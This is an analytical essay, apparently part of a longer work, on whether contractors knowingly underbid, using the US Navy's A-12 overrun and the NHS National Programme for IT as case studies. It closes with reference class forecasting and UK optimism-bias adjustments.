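Boeing itself disclosed its planned loss on the tanker, but outsiders usually see such figures only if an investigator can demand them. Investigators did obtain them for the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy's carriers. In April 1990 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the programme was on track. Five weeks later the contractors announced that it would cost more than they could afford. Auditors, a Navy inquiry and the courts then examined the estimates the companies had made while reassuring the Pentagon.

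### The award

McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988 and agreed to split the work, and any profit or loss, about equally. It was a fixed-price incentive contract, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The target price was $4.379 billion, including $398 million in profit, and the contractors would pay everything above a ceiling of $4.777 billion. They promised eight test aircraft, the first to fly in June 1990. They also gave the Navy options to buy the first few small batches of production aircraft at capped prices.

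Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *McDonnell Team Expected to Win Bomber Contract* said a team that included Grumman and Northrop had offered a "substantially higher" price, but did not say how much higher.

The winners were soon in trouble. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that they had little experience with the composite materials the aircraft needed and had allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when 14 was normal. They were also on rival teams for an Air Force fighter, and one Pentagon analyst thought this made them reluctant to share technology with each other.

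### An overrun in the contractors' own data

Every month the contractors sent the Navy a report that compared the work they had finished with the money they had spent. Analysts use such reports to calculate

cost performance index = budgeted cost of finished work ÷ actual cost of that work.

By December 1990 the A-12's cost performance index was 0.71, meaning each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. At that rate, the whole job would have cost about $5.6 billion instead of the target of $3.98 billion, well above the ceiling.

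As early as July 1989, a Navy cost analyst calculated that the contract might exceed its ceiling by $200 million. That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff put the possible overrun at $500 million, but they withdrew their warning after the Navy Secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

The Pentagon office that normally checked contractors' costs couldn't see the A-12's reports until 26 March 1990, because the programme was so secret. Wayne Abba, then a senior analyst there, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that a colleague read the reports that day and told their boss, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the data himself and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. He took the outside view, comparing the A-12 with earlier aircraft programmes at a similar stage, and needed no more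 than a day or two.

The table compares his figure with others from the time. The last two rows come from GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991).

| Date | Who made the estimate | Overrun above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Navy cost analyst | $200 million |
| October 1989 | Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million |
| March 1990 | Christle | at least $1 billion |
| April 1990 | General Dynamics' chief executive | at most $100–300 million |
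| April 1990 | McDonnell Douglas | none |
| Mid-1990 | General Dynamics, for its accounts | $800 million |
| January 1991 | Both contractors | about $600 million |
| January 1991 | Navy programme office | $2.7 billion |

Even Christle's minimum was far below the Navy's final estimate, so a low forecast in the spring of 1990 doesn't by itself suggest a lie. He also found the overrun in the contractors' own reports, so they don't seem to have falsified their spending. He disputed their forecast for the rest of the work.

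### Assurances in April, bad news in June

Betti heard the billion-dollar figure on 4 April. Abba writes that Betti wanted to call the companies' chief executives at once, but his advisers asked him to wait because sensitive contract changes were under negotiation. He spoke to both companies on 13 April.

Accounts differ on what General Dynamics told Betti. Abba says the company told him that costs could exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million and that it could absorb the excess. The Department of Defense Inspector General says chief executive Stanley Pace told Betti that he still expected to finish within the ceiling. In that version, Pace gave the range only later, when the Navy's investigators asked what he had thought at the time. The second version is probably more accurate, because it quotes the investigators directly. If so, Pace kept a doubt to himself. But he described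 the overrun as a risk, and he may sincerely have expected to avoid it. He also told Betti that day that he had ordered an independent review of the programme's cost and schedule, which would have been odd if he was hiding an overrun.

The evidence against McDonnell Douglas is stronger. Its aircraft division produced an estimate above the ceiling on 5 April, and eight days later the company told Betti that costs would stay within the ceiling. Pentagon auditors later found this estimate and another, dated 29 May, that was also above the ceiling. The April estimate is evidence of deceit only if the division's president, who spoke to Betti, believed it, and the Inspector General's report doesn't establish whether he had seen it. The company later lowered its forecast by counting on future savings, and he may already have been counting on them when he spoke to Betti.

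At least one senior manager knew that the programme's reports were too favourable. In March 1990 A.L. Briggs, McDonnell Douglas's vice president for manufacturing, found "serious differences" between the status reports and conditions on the shop floor, according to a report by him that the trial judge quoted in the later lawsuit (Hodges, 2007, *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States of America*). The status reports put the first flight in December 1990, but Briggs expected it four to six months later. His estimate was also much too optimistic. By January 1991 the date had slipped to September 1992. Briggs also wrote that General Dynamics' engineers had "designed an airplane that GD Manufacturing could not build".

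Cheney testified on 26 April that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and that the contractors would finish development within the ceiling. On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors announced that development would overrun by more than they could absorb, that the first flight would be late again, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

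The contractors had told the Navy's programme manager some of the bad news before they got the order, although the sequence of events makes it look as if they had held it back until then. On 25 April they acknowledged being "at or over ceiling", and on 4 May they told him that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. The order also wasn't clearly a good deal for them, because its price was fixed. General Dynamics soon expected the six aircraft to cost the team $52 million more than the Navy would pay. The order may still have been valuable to the contractors, since it committed the Navy more deeply to the programme.

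### One programme, two sets of accounts

For the quarter that ended on 30 June 1990, General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the A-12. McDonnell Douglas, which also had a half share, reported none. The House Armed Services Committee asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to find out why.

General Dynamics expected development costs to exceed the ceiling by $800 million and recorded its half, $400 million. It added $26 million for its half of the loss on the six production aircraft, and $24 million to cancel profit it had already recorded.

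McDonnell Douglas reached a projected loss of zero in two steps. First, it cut about $390 million from an earlier estimate that it and General Dynamics had prepared for McDonnell Douglas's part of the work. The cuts relied on moving or laying off engineers, company-wide savings and lower purchasing costs. If the partners had split that saving equally, McDonnell Douglas's share of the $800 million overrun would have fallen from $400 million to about $205 million. Second, it assumed that the Navy would pay claims large enough to cover the remaining loss, although the team had not yet submitted any.

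The Inspector General rejected both assumptions. She called the savings "vague and unsupported", objected to counting unfiled claims, and concluded that McDonnell Douglas should have reported the potential loss.

McDonnell Douglas had at least warned its investors that the contract could become unprofitable if the savings did not materialize. But on 27 June the two chief executives asked the Navy Secretary to make the government liable for all costs above the ceiling. McDonnell Douglas was therefore telling the Navy that the overrun was too big to absorb, yet a few days later it closed a quarter in which it reported no loss. It could avoid a loss on an overrun that large only if the Navy paid, and there is no sign that the Navy had agreed to.

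The two sets of accounts are strong evidence that McDonnell Douglas chose favourable assumptions. They are weaker evidence that it disbelieved them, because a company under financial pressure can talk itself into expecting savings. Auditors described McDonnell Douglas's finances that autumn as "weak when compared to industry standards", so it had good reason to avoid a large loss. In December 1990 the team finally submitted claims for $1.4 billion, including costs it expected to incur as late as 1994. The Inspector General thought the claims were really a proposal to rewrite the contract.

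### Why a low forecast brought in more cash

The contractors also had a more immediate reason to keep their forecast below the ceiling. The Navy reimbursed 80 percent of their costs each month and held back the rest until they reached a milestone. Once the forecast rises above the ceiling, the government has to reduce these payments, because otherwise it would be paying for an overrun that belongs to the contractor. It multiplies them by

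loss ratio = contract ceiling ÷ estimate at completion.

In September 1990 the government estimated a cost at completion of $5.35 billion and applied a ratio of 90.4 percent. By then the contractors were spending up to about $150 million a month. On that amount, the ratio would reduce the Navy's payment from $120 million to about $108 million.

Auditors found that the Navy had overpaid the contractors by $227 million because neither company had used an acceptable estimate. McDonnell Douglas had left its two higher estimates out of its payment requests from April to July, and General Dynamics had not submitted accurate estimates for May and June. The Navy recovered the money by making no payment in August and reducing the next three, but the government lost about $4.2 million in interest.

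The Navy's inquiry, led by its deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, found that managers at both companies were under pressure to bring in as much cash as possible. Beach said this "would create an incentive to be optimistic", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But optimism is a better explanation for making a low estimate than for leaving out an estimate that already exists.

The auditors referred the payment requests to criminal investigators, and the Securities and Exchange Commission began an informal inquiry into the two companies' accounts. Both investigations were still open when the Inspector General reported in February 1991. The announcement of the final settlement in 2014 mentions no charges from either investigation, which is weak evidence that there were none.

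### What officials held back

Beach concluded that the contractors should have reported the expected overrun during the Pentagon's aircraft review that spring, but he also blamed the Navy. Abba, summarizing the inquiry, calls the cost control systems at both companies' plants "excellent". Analysts had read the trends correctly and reported them, but managers had not relied on the reports.

The programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, received the Navy analyst's warning in 1989. In his reports that November and the following February, he replaced her estimate with a lower one because he believed the contractors' performance would improve. Christle briefed him on the billion-dollar overrun on 29 March 1990, but Elberfeld said at a briefing on 14 April that the programme was "on track". Beach did accept his claim that he had repeatedly warned his superiors of "major challenges". Elberfeld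 may well have been sincerely optimistic until the contractors spoke frankly to him on 4 May.

After that, Elberfeld tried to report the overrun. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to take it to Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Calvert said that if he brought Cann a problem without a solution, "he may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld proposed a candid briefing. Calvert had him reduce it to a two-page paper, which then shrank to one page, and finally told him not to bring it. Elberfeld did not mention the overrun at a meeting with Cann about the order for the six aircraft.

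Calvert's remark is better evidence of deliberate concealment than anything the investigators reported from the contractors' side, because it includes a motive. But Calvert worked for the organisation that was supposed to be checking the contractors, and he was concealing the news from his own superior.

The Navy had also approved contract milestones before the work on them was complete. Beach wrote that the contractors, with the Navy's approval, had "fostered the illusion" of passing milestones when they had only postponed the work. The contractors' reports would have agreed with the Navy's, but that agreement was little evidence that the work had been done.

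Cheney heard about the overrun twice. At a briefing on 28 March, an official mentioned "a few hundred million", and on 5 April the same official raised it to $1 billion. Neither figure led to much discussion. On 17 April, Betti sent Cheney a memo that passed on the contractors' views but left out Christle's estimate. Betti later said he saw Christle as "a new kid on the block" on this programme. The Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in the department had deliberately suppressed the estimate, but she blamed Betti for accepting general assurances that he had asked for.

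The Navy inquiry found Betti's conduct appropriate, and Abba thinks Betti did more than any predecessor to make the Pentagon take costs seriously. Neither opinion is fully independent, because Betti had appointed Christle and two others from his organisation to the inquiry team, and Abba worked for Christle. Betti resigned in December 1990. The Navy Secretary forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another admiral and Elberfeld, who stayed on the promotion list.

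Secrecy made all this easier. In January 1990, members of the Pentagon's independent cost group visited General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth and had to hand over their notes for a security check. The company lost one set of notes, then decided that they had contained nothing classified. Congress was also badly informed. The official report it received on 25 April still gave June 1990 as the first flight date, according to GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990). The next report arrived on 29 October, after both houses had passed the defence budget.

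### Twenty-three years in court

The contractors needed a bailout, which Cheney refused. On 7 January 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract for default, meaning failure to perform. By then the contractors had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, according to Spiers's *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2013). The Navy had received no aircraft and demanded $1.35 billion back.

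The contractors sued to have the cancellation treated as a termination for the government's convenience. If they won, the government would owe them about $1.2 billion, rather than them owing the government, a difference of more than $2.5 billion before interest.

The contractors also argued that the Air Force had withheld what it had learned about stealth from building the B-2 and F-117A. US contract law allows this defence if a contractor took on a job without vital knowledge, the government knew this and failed to provide it, and nothing in the specifications alerted the contractor to ask for it. The argument had some support inside the Pentagon. Hodges notes that Eleanor Spector, a senior procurement official, had opposed a fixed price for the A-12. She agreed to it only after she was assured that the government would share its stealth technology, and she predicted that the job could not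 be done without it. The Air Force eventually released much of the information, but the contractors said it came too late.

No court could decide whether they were right, because the government invoked its privilege to keep military secrets out of the trial.

Hodges first ruled for the contractors. He found in 1996 that the Pentagon had used default as a pretext, and in 1998 he awarded them $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Favors General Dynamics, Boeing*. (Boeing had bought McDonnell Douglas.) The appeals court overturned this in 1999. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Hodges had made the award without considering whether the contractors were in default. He upheld the cancellation in 2001 and, after another appeal, in 2007, finding that the contractors could not have met the schedule. Abba testified for the government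 in the 2001 trial, which is another reason to read his account with some caution.

In 2009 the Federal Circuit affirmed the ruling, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2011. It held that if secrecy prevents a court from hearing a contractor's plausible defence, the court should leave both sides as they were before the lawsuit. The companies settled in 2014 by giving the Navy aircraft and services worth $400 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*. The government paid nothing. The settlement was worth about 30 percent of the Navy's original demand, excluding interest.

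Most of the A-12 litigation concerned schedules and secrecy, but one ruling in the mid-1990s addressed the contractors' honesty. The government had accused them of withholding information about the programme's problems. According to Flight International, Judge Hodges found it "manifestly clear" that the government could not prove this, and said that cross-examination had discredited its evidence.

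That ruling deserves considerable weight, because neither Beach nor the Inspector General had to test their evidence against the companies' lawyers. It is also consistent with the Navy's programme manager having known about the overrun before the June announcement. But the failure to prove concealment by the team does not show that every assurance was sincere. McDonnell Douglas's two unused estimates are hard to reconcile with what it told Betti and with its requests for payment, so at least some misrepresentation by that company is likely, though not certain. The case against General Dynamics is weaker, because its chief executive ordered an independent review and the company then recorded its loss.

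### Was the bid honest?

Even if McDonnell Douglas misled the Pentagon in 1990, the team may have believed its price in 1988. There is much less evidence about the bid. None of the investigations described here reported an internal estimate from before the award that was higher than the price. That is only weak evidence that no such estimate existed, because the investigations examined what the contractors reported in 1989 and 1990, not how they had prepared their offer.

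The contractors did have a motive to buy in. The Navy planned to buy 858 aircraft at about $87 million each, so if the contractors had foreseen the $2.7 billion overrun, they could have recovered it by adding $3.1 million to the price of each aircraft. Boeing could not have hoped to recover its tanker losses so easily. The capped prices covered only the first few batches, and GAO reported that some of those caps would lapse if the Navy didn't provide enough money, which would let the contractors renegotiate without a rival. But the Navy intended to make the two partners compete against each other for production orders, which would have limited what they could recover.

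Honest error explains the low price at least as well as deliberate underestimation does. The nine-month assembly plan and the lack of experience with composites suggest that the team didn't understand how hard the job was. If the contractors expected to receive the Air Force's stealth knowledge, their price may have been reasonable under that assumption, which turned out to be wrong.

The Navy may also have contributed to the underestimate by choosing the lower price from the team that knew less about what a stealth aircraft would cost. Northrop, on the losing team, had better reason to know because it was already building the B-2 for the Air Force. By April 1990 the winning team had more than two years of its own cost data, so its managers could no longer claim the same ignorance.

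## Why did suppliers bid for the UK National Programme for IT and then leave?

In 2003 and 2004, four large companies signed contracts to supply England's hospitals with new software they had not finished developing. The UK's National Programme for IT aimed to give every patient of the National Health Service (NHS) an electronic record that any clinician treating them could open. The Department of Health divided England into five regions and awarded a ten-year contract for each, worth about £5 billion in total. Accenture, a consultancy, won two, and BT, Fujitsu and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) won one each. The department wanted basic systems in place by the end of 2007 and everything finished by 2010. All four companies lost large sums, and two had left the programme by the middle of 2008.

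### More than half off the price

The department's IT agency, later called NHS Connecting for Health, ran the competition very quickly. According to *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, the agency received 160 responses to its notice for eight main contracts, five regional and three national. It signed all eight within a year, whereas a single large private-finance contract took 27 months on average. Public buyers often settle the details with one preferred bidder, but the agency negotiated with at least two finalists for each contract, so each firm knew until the end that it could still lose.

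Bidders also had to fill in a standard financial template, which let the agency compare bids on the same basis and identify where a firm could cut its costs, its allowance for risk or its profit. The eight winners lowered their prices by £6.8 billion between their first and final bids. The contracts came to £6.2 billion, so if the two figures cover the same work, the winners first asked for about £13 billion and then cut that by more than half.

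First offers are partly bargaining positions, and the work may have changed during the negotiations. But profit is very unlikely to have been half of the original price, so unless the agency also dropped a lot of work, much of the reduction must have come from lower expected costs or smaller allowances for risk.

Comparing bids line by line can even produce a price that no bidder ever believed. Suppose two firms each bid 110.

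| | Firm A | Firm B | Lower figure on each line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Allowance for risk | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Profit | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Price | 110 | 110 | 92 |

If the buyer persuades both firms to match the lower figure on every line, the price falls to 92. But Firm A's expected cost may be low because it plans to use cheap, untried software, which is also why it wants a large allowance for risk. A bid that combines A's cost with B's allowance matches neither firm's forecast. The National Audit Office says the templates helped the agency bring prices down, but doesn't say that the agency pushed bidders this far. In 2006 it praised the procurement and recommended it as an example to other departments.

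### A fixed price for unsettled work

The suppliers took on most of the risk of the work costing more than they expected. Apart from some advance payments, the agency would pay for a system only once it worked. A supplier that missed a key date had to pay money into a blocked account, and the later it delivered, the less it could recover. Parent companies guaranteed between £50 million and £500 million per contract in case of default. If a software subcontractor failed, the supplier had to find another without raising its price. It also had to keep the technology up to date within the original contract value, and the agency tightly controlled the pricing of changes.

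These terms would have been demanding even for a well-defined job, and much of this one was still undefined. The contracts set delivery dates only for the first phase. According to the National Audit Office, there was "no engineering basis" for choosing dates for the second and third phases. The agency left the scope of the third phase open so that it could respond to changing clinical priorities. The department did not consult NHS staff widely until most of the buying was over, partly because it didn't want to raise expectations it might not meet. Bidders therefore had to price a system for hospitals before most of the people who would use it had said what they needed.

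The agency made the finalists demonstrate their systems to users in a simulated setting. This was sensible, but a demonstration can't show how long it will take to finish the parts not yet written.

### Two suppliers left and two stayed

| Supplier | Original region | Reported loss | What happened to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | North East; East | $450 million provision | Transferred to CSC by 2007 |
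| Fujitsu | South | About £340 million | Terminated by the department in 2008 |
| BT | London | £1.6 billion write-off, due mainly to the NHS | Renegotiated in 2010 |
| CSC | North West and West Midlands | About $1.5 billion write-off | Renegotiated after years of talks |

The figures in the table aren't strictly comparable. Accenture's $450 million was a forecast of future losses, and BT's write-off included other customers' contracts. Fujitsu's figure is the least certain, because Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu quit NHS project as terms were unaffordable, MPs told* reports only that its losses "are understood to be" about that much.

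Accenture left the programme despite the threat of enormous penalties in its contracts, and it got out fairly cheaply given those terms. When it handed its two regions to CSC, it kept £110 million of the £173 million it had received, but it still made a heavy loss.

#### Fujitsu's dispute

Fujitsu chose a US company, IDX, to supply its software, but lost confidence in it in 2005 and switched to another, Cerner. The switch put the first phases about 18 months behind schedule. In 2007 Fujitsu opened talks to "reset" its £896 million contract. It withdrew from the talks in 2008, and the department terminated the contract that May. Peter Hutchinson, who ran Fujitsu's UK public-sector business, told MPs that the company had still been willing to deliver on the original terms. He had an incentive to say so, because Fujitsu was about to claim compensation for losing the contract.

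Hutchinson blamed changes requested by hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run hospitals. Trusts in the South had asked for 650 changes before they would accept the system, according to The Register (2008), and he called this "contract creep". In Management in Practice's *Constant changes drove Fujitsu away* (2008), he put the number at 615 and complained that trusts withheld payment to force changes through.

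The department gave MPs a different account. The National Audit Office's 2011 update, also titled *The National Programme for IT in the NHS*, includes both versions. Fujitsu regarded all the requests as new work that needed more money, while the department thought most were repairs needed to make Fujitsu's system fit for purpose. If the trusts kept asking for new features, Fujitsu's original price might have been reasonable for the original work, but it was too low if they were asking for a system that did what Fujitsu had promised.

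An arbitration tribunal has probably examined this question, but the public can't read its conclusions. Fujitsu sought up to £700 million, and the Law Gazette reported wide interest in the claim as a test of whether the government could make suppliers bear the risk of developing IT systems. British media reported in 2014 that Fujitsu had won, but Bergin later reported for Reuters that the arbitration was still under way and that Fujitsu thought it might take another two years. HSJ's *Still counting the cost of NPfIT* reported that the department paid the company £65.2 million in October 2017. Digital Health News' *Department close to settling 10-year NPfIT legal battle with Fujitsu* (2018) put a further payment at around £400 million, but neither side would comment.

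If that is right, Fujitsu received about £465 million, more than its reported loss in 2008, though ten years of interest and legal costs would account for some of the difference. A firm could end up in much the same position by bidding low and recovering the money through a claim, or because its customer kept changing the job and then wrongly dismissed it. Digital Health News' opinion piece *The husky that came back to bite* complained that the judgment remained secret even though the department had by then spent £31.5 million on legal fees.

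#### Better terms for those who stayed

BT and CSC gained bargaining power once their rivals had left. MPs warned that relying on two suppliers weakened the department's position (UK Parliament, 2009). BT's London contract originally covered 32 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, and 1,243 family doctors' practices. In 2010 BT and the department cut this to 15 acute trusts and no practices, but the price fell by only £73 million, or 7 percent, from £1,021 million. The National Audit Office explains that the department was paying more for systems tailored to each hospital.

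BT also took over part of Fujitsu's region for £454 million. New systems for three acute trusts there cost 47 percent more than the same system in London, although BT said it was delivering them differently. Even if all £454 million had been profit, it would have covered less than a third of BT's £1.6 billion write-off.

CSC's contracts eventually fell in value from £3.1 billion to £2.2 billion. CSC also received compensation for giving up its exclusive right to supply much of England, according to a Guardian article archived as News Sniffer's *NHS computer systems contractor agrees to pay $190m penalty*. These improved terms are poor evidence of what the suppliers planned in 2003. A bidder might have hoped to renegotiate once the NHS depended on it, but it could hardly have expected two of its three rivals to drop out.

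### Reports of progress

The agency paid suppliers only for working systems, so they had less to gain from exaggerating their progress than the A-12's builders, whom the Navy paid every month. By March 2006 the agency had spent £654 million on the main contracts instead of the planned £1,448 million, so the delays were clear from its payments.

Forecasts remained optimistic all the same. CSC was installing Lorenzo, software made by the British company iSoft. CSC agreed a recovery plan with the agency, missed the new dates too, and then agreed a second plan that put parts of the first phase 19 to 22 months late. Fujitsu was 18 months late. Yet in June 2006 the plan was still to finish the whole programme by 2010. Two years later, the National Audit Office expected completion in 2014–15, and by 2011 it doubted that the suppliers could finish even by 2015–16.

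The agency knew about the early delays and kept the 2010 date, so a supplier that promised to catch up was not necessarily deceiving it. Both had reasons to hope the later phases would go faster. Neither could easily have shown that those phases wouldn't, because their dates had no engineering basis.

Even the number of finished systems could be uncertain. The National Audit Office's 2011 report gives the number of acute trusts that had received CSC's system as 10 in the text and 4 in a table, out of 97 under contract. CSC had also installed 81 interim systems in trusts that could not wait, though the department had not previously regarded these systems as meeting the programme's aims. The auditors complained that the suppliers' figures did not match those the department had sent a day earlier, and the department could not explain the differences in the time available. Such discrepancies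 can arise without anyone lying, but they make it hard for a supplier and its customer to agree on how late the systems are.

### Accounts for investors

Suppliers were paid on delivery, so they spent heavily for years before receiving much money. Whether that spending was an investment or a loss depended on their forecasts for the rest of the contract, so investors had to rely on them. In 2006 the Guardian reported that BT had received £1.3 million for two years' work. BT replied that it was confident of making money on the London contract and had "no need to write off any money". Three years later it issued profit warnings related to the contract.

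BT may well have believed this in 2006. The evidence that CSC misled its investors is much stronger. In June 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged CSC and eight former executives with accounting fraud, partly over the NHS contract. CSC and five of the executives settled without admitting or denying the findings, and CSC paid a $190 million penalty.

*SEC Charges Computer Sciences Corporation & Former Executives With Accounting Fraud* (Goldin and Cohn, 2015) reports the SEC's findings on CSC's NHS contract, which could have brought in $5.4 billion but carried penalties of up to $160,000 a day for missed deadlines. The NHS agreed to waive the penalties in return for a firm delivery date, and CSC then realised it would miss that date as well. Robert Sutcliffe, its finance director for the contract, calculated that CSC would make a significant loss instead of the 16 percent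 profit margin it had forecast. The SEC alleged that he then ran a "gap closing" exercise, adding items to the accounting model to restore the profit. CSC continued to report the 16 percent margin.

According to the SEC's *Wilfred Robert Sutcliffe, Edward Parker, and Christopher Edwards* (2015), the added items had "no basis in reality" and overstated CSC's earnings by about $200 million in one quarter. Sutcliffe settled that September, also without admitting or denying the allegations, and had to give up $6,003 in pay plus interest. If that was all he gained, he had little financial reason to do it. His superiors had more at stake. Michael Laphen, the chief executive, returned over $3.7 million in pay, though this recovery didn't require proof that he had falsified anything himself.

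CSC then offered to cut its price by about 10 percent if it could provide 30 percent less, which would have raised the price of the remaining work by about 29 percent. The NHS refused, but CSC used the proposed terms in its accounts as if the NHS had accepted them. McDonnell Douglas had done something similar on the A-12 when it counted on claims that the Navy had not agreed to pay.

CSC also borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from the NHS at more than 6 percent interest to meet its cash targets, though it could have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere. The SEC said Michael Mancuso, the chief financial officer, concealed the arrangement and told investors that CSC was hitting its targets "the old fashioned hard way". The borrowing also led to bonuses senior executives would not otherwise have received.

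If the SEC was right, this was strategic misrepresentation, since Sutcliffe replaced his forecast with a more favourable one that he had no grounds to believe. But the victims were CSC's shareholders. The NHS knew the contract was going badly and had written to CSC many times to say that CSC was in default. The case also concerns CSC's accounts for 2009 to 2011, long after the bid, and the SEC said the fraud began after CSC learned that it would lose money.

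#### The iSoft prosecution

British regulators prosecuted former directors of iSoft, but the case was not about the NHS programme. According to *Taxpayer left with huge bill after ex-iSoft execs cleared after seven years*, the central allegation was that by November 2003 iSoft was already counting revenue from a £42.8 million Irish health contract that did not become firm until 2005.

Three of the directors stood trial in 2012. Clifford Chance's *FSA Update* (2012) reports that the jury could not reach verdicts after more than three months of evidence and almost two weeks of deliberation. The judge stopped the retrial in 2013 after a dispute about the handling of an exhibit led to procedural problems that the court could not resolve. The Financial Conduct Authority decided against a third trial and also dropped the case against a fourth director, who had been too ill to stand trial. The collapse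 of the retrial does not show whether iSoft's accounts were honest, and even convictions would have been little evidence of how the programme's suppliers prepared their bids.

### Why did they sign?

Many people have blamed the buyer. In 2011 Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee of MPs that examined the programme, called the attempt to build a single system for the whole NHS "a massive risk" that had proved unworkable (UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011)). In 2013, according to UK Parliament, MPs listed "poor negotiating capability" among the programme's shortcomings, although auditors had held up the same negotiations as a model in 2006.

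The criticism of the buyer is largely fair, because the department asked for a fixed price before anyone could say what the later phases would involve or when they would finish. That explains why the job was hard to price, but not why four experienced companies agreed to a price that proved far too low when each could have refused to sign.

The suppliers may have been buying in. Winning a region would have put a supplier in a good position to win more NHS work for years, and the winners cut their opening prices by more than half under pressure. But the contracts made a planned loss unusually hard to recover, because the agency controlled the price of changes, paid late and could replace a supplier that failed. The companies also did not announce a loss soon after winning, unlike Boeing with its tanker and its drone. If CSC originally expected the 16 percent margin, it was not planning to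 lose money, though its forecast may have depended on profitable changes that never came.

CSC's decision to take over Accenture's two regions is better evidence of sincere optimism. By then CSC had about three years' experience of the work, had already needed two recovery plans, and could see that Accenture expected to lose $450 million. A company that knew it had underpriced its own region would have had little reason to take on two more at similar prices. CSC may have got better terms than Accenture had, or hoped that a larger share of the programme would give it more power over the NHS. Still, the simplest explanation is that CSC thought it could succeed where Accenture had failed.

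The suppliers' choice of software also points to honest error. BT and Fujitsu won their contracts separately, yet both planned to use IDX and later switched to Cerner. The winner's curse may have lowered the winning prices further, but it can't explain why several bidders made the same mistake.

There is very little testimony from people who prepared the bids. The closest comes from Andrew Rollerson, a Fujitsu manager who warned at a conference in February 2007 that the programme might deliver "a camel, and not the racehorse". Fujitsu suspended him after the press reported it. ITPro's *Suspended Fujitsu healthcare head tells government about NHS IT concerns* says that he had been in charge of the tender, but the witness list in the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twentieth Report* describes him only as a former practice lead in Fujitsu's consulting unit. He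 told MPs that the press had taken his remarks out of context and that the programme's current plan "can be achieved, but it is ambitious and risky", according to Digital Health News' *Suspended Fujitsu exec tells MPs NPfIT needs leadership* (2007). This suggests he still believed Fujitsu could deliver the system, but he did not address whether it could do so for £896 million.

The evidence therefore favours honest misjudgement, made worse by a buyer that negotiated away much of the allowance for error. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has published what the suppliers expected the work to cost when they signed. The losing bids would show how far the winners' bids differed from their rivals'. The most useful documents would be the agency's own templates, which broke down bids into costs, risk and profit. If the £6.8 billion came mainly out of the risk allowances, researchers would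 then need to find out whether the suppliers' own staff had warned them that the risks remained.

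## Which remedies depend on whether the error was deliberate?

Harsher contracts would probably not have saved the NHS suppliers if they sincerely misjudged the work, since the ones they signed were already harsh. If they knew their prices were too low, they already had a better forecast, so a better forecasting method would not have helped. A buyer planning its next contract seldom knows which of these happened last time, so it has to consider what each remedy assumes about the cause and what the remedy does if that assumption is wrong.

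### Correcting an honest forecast

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2005) describes three steps in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*. The planner first picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough to resemble hers. She then works out how far their costs differed from their estimates. Finally, she compares her project with that record and raises her estimate accordingly.

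Suppose a city's planners estimate that a tram line will cost £200 million. They find ten comparable lines, which overran by 0, 10, 20, 25, 35, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 110 percent. An uplift of 35 percent would have covered five of the ten, so a budget of £270 million has about an even chance of being enough. An uplift of 70 percent would have covered nine, so a funder that will accept only a 10 percent risk of an overrun would need a budget of £340 million. Flyvbjerg gives similar figures for UK railways, with an uplift of 40 percent for even odds and 68 percent for a 10 percent risk, which would add £1.6 billion or £2.7 billion to a £4 billion railway.

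Planners may need a formal procedure because people can know how similar projects went and still not use that knowledge. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

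The UK Treasury has required government departments to correct for optimism since 2003. The *Green Book* (2026) is the UK government's general guide to appraising projects. The accompanying *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells appraisers to adjust their estimates using data from past or similar projects, and supplies standard percentages for those who have no better data. For transport schemes, the government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires an uplift based on the outside view.

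#### Did British budgets become more accurate?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared large UK transport projects approved after 2003 with an earlier Treasury review of public procurement and with US transport projects that did not use the method.

| | Projects | Average overrun | Finished within budget | Intended share within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, before 2003 | 50 | 38% | – | – |
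| UK, after 2003 | 39 | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| US, without the method | 68 | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The fall from 38 to 5 percent probably overstates the improvement. The earlier review covered public procurement in general, but 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. Park also measured costs from the approval of construction, when the design was complete, and so missed any earlier increases.

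The later budgets also included the uplift, which by itself narrows the gap. A project estimated at 100 that costs 140 has overrun by 40 percent, but if the uplift had raised its budget to 135, the overrun would be under 4 percent. That is still a real gain, because the Treasury wanted realistic budgets, but it can happen without anyone getting better at forecasting.

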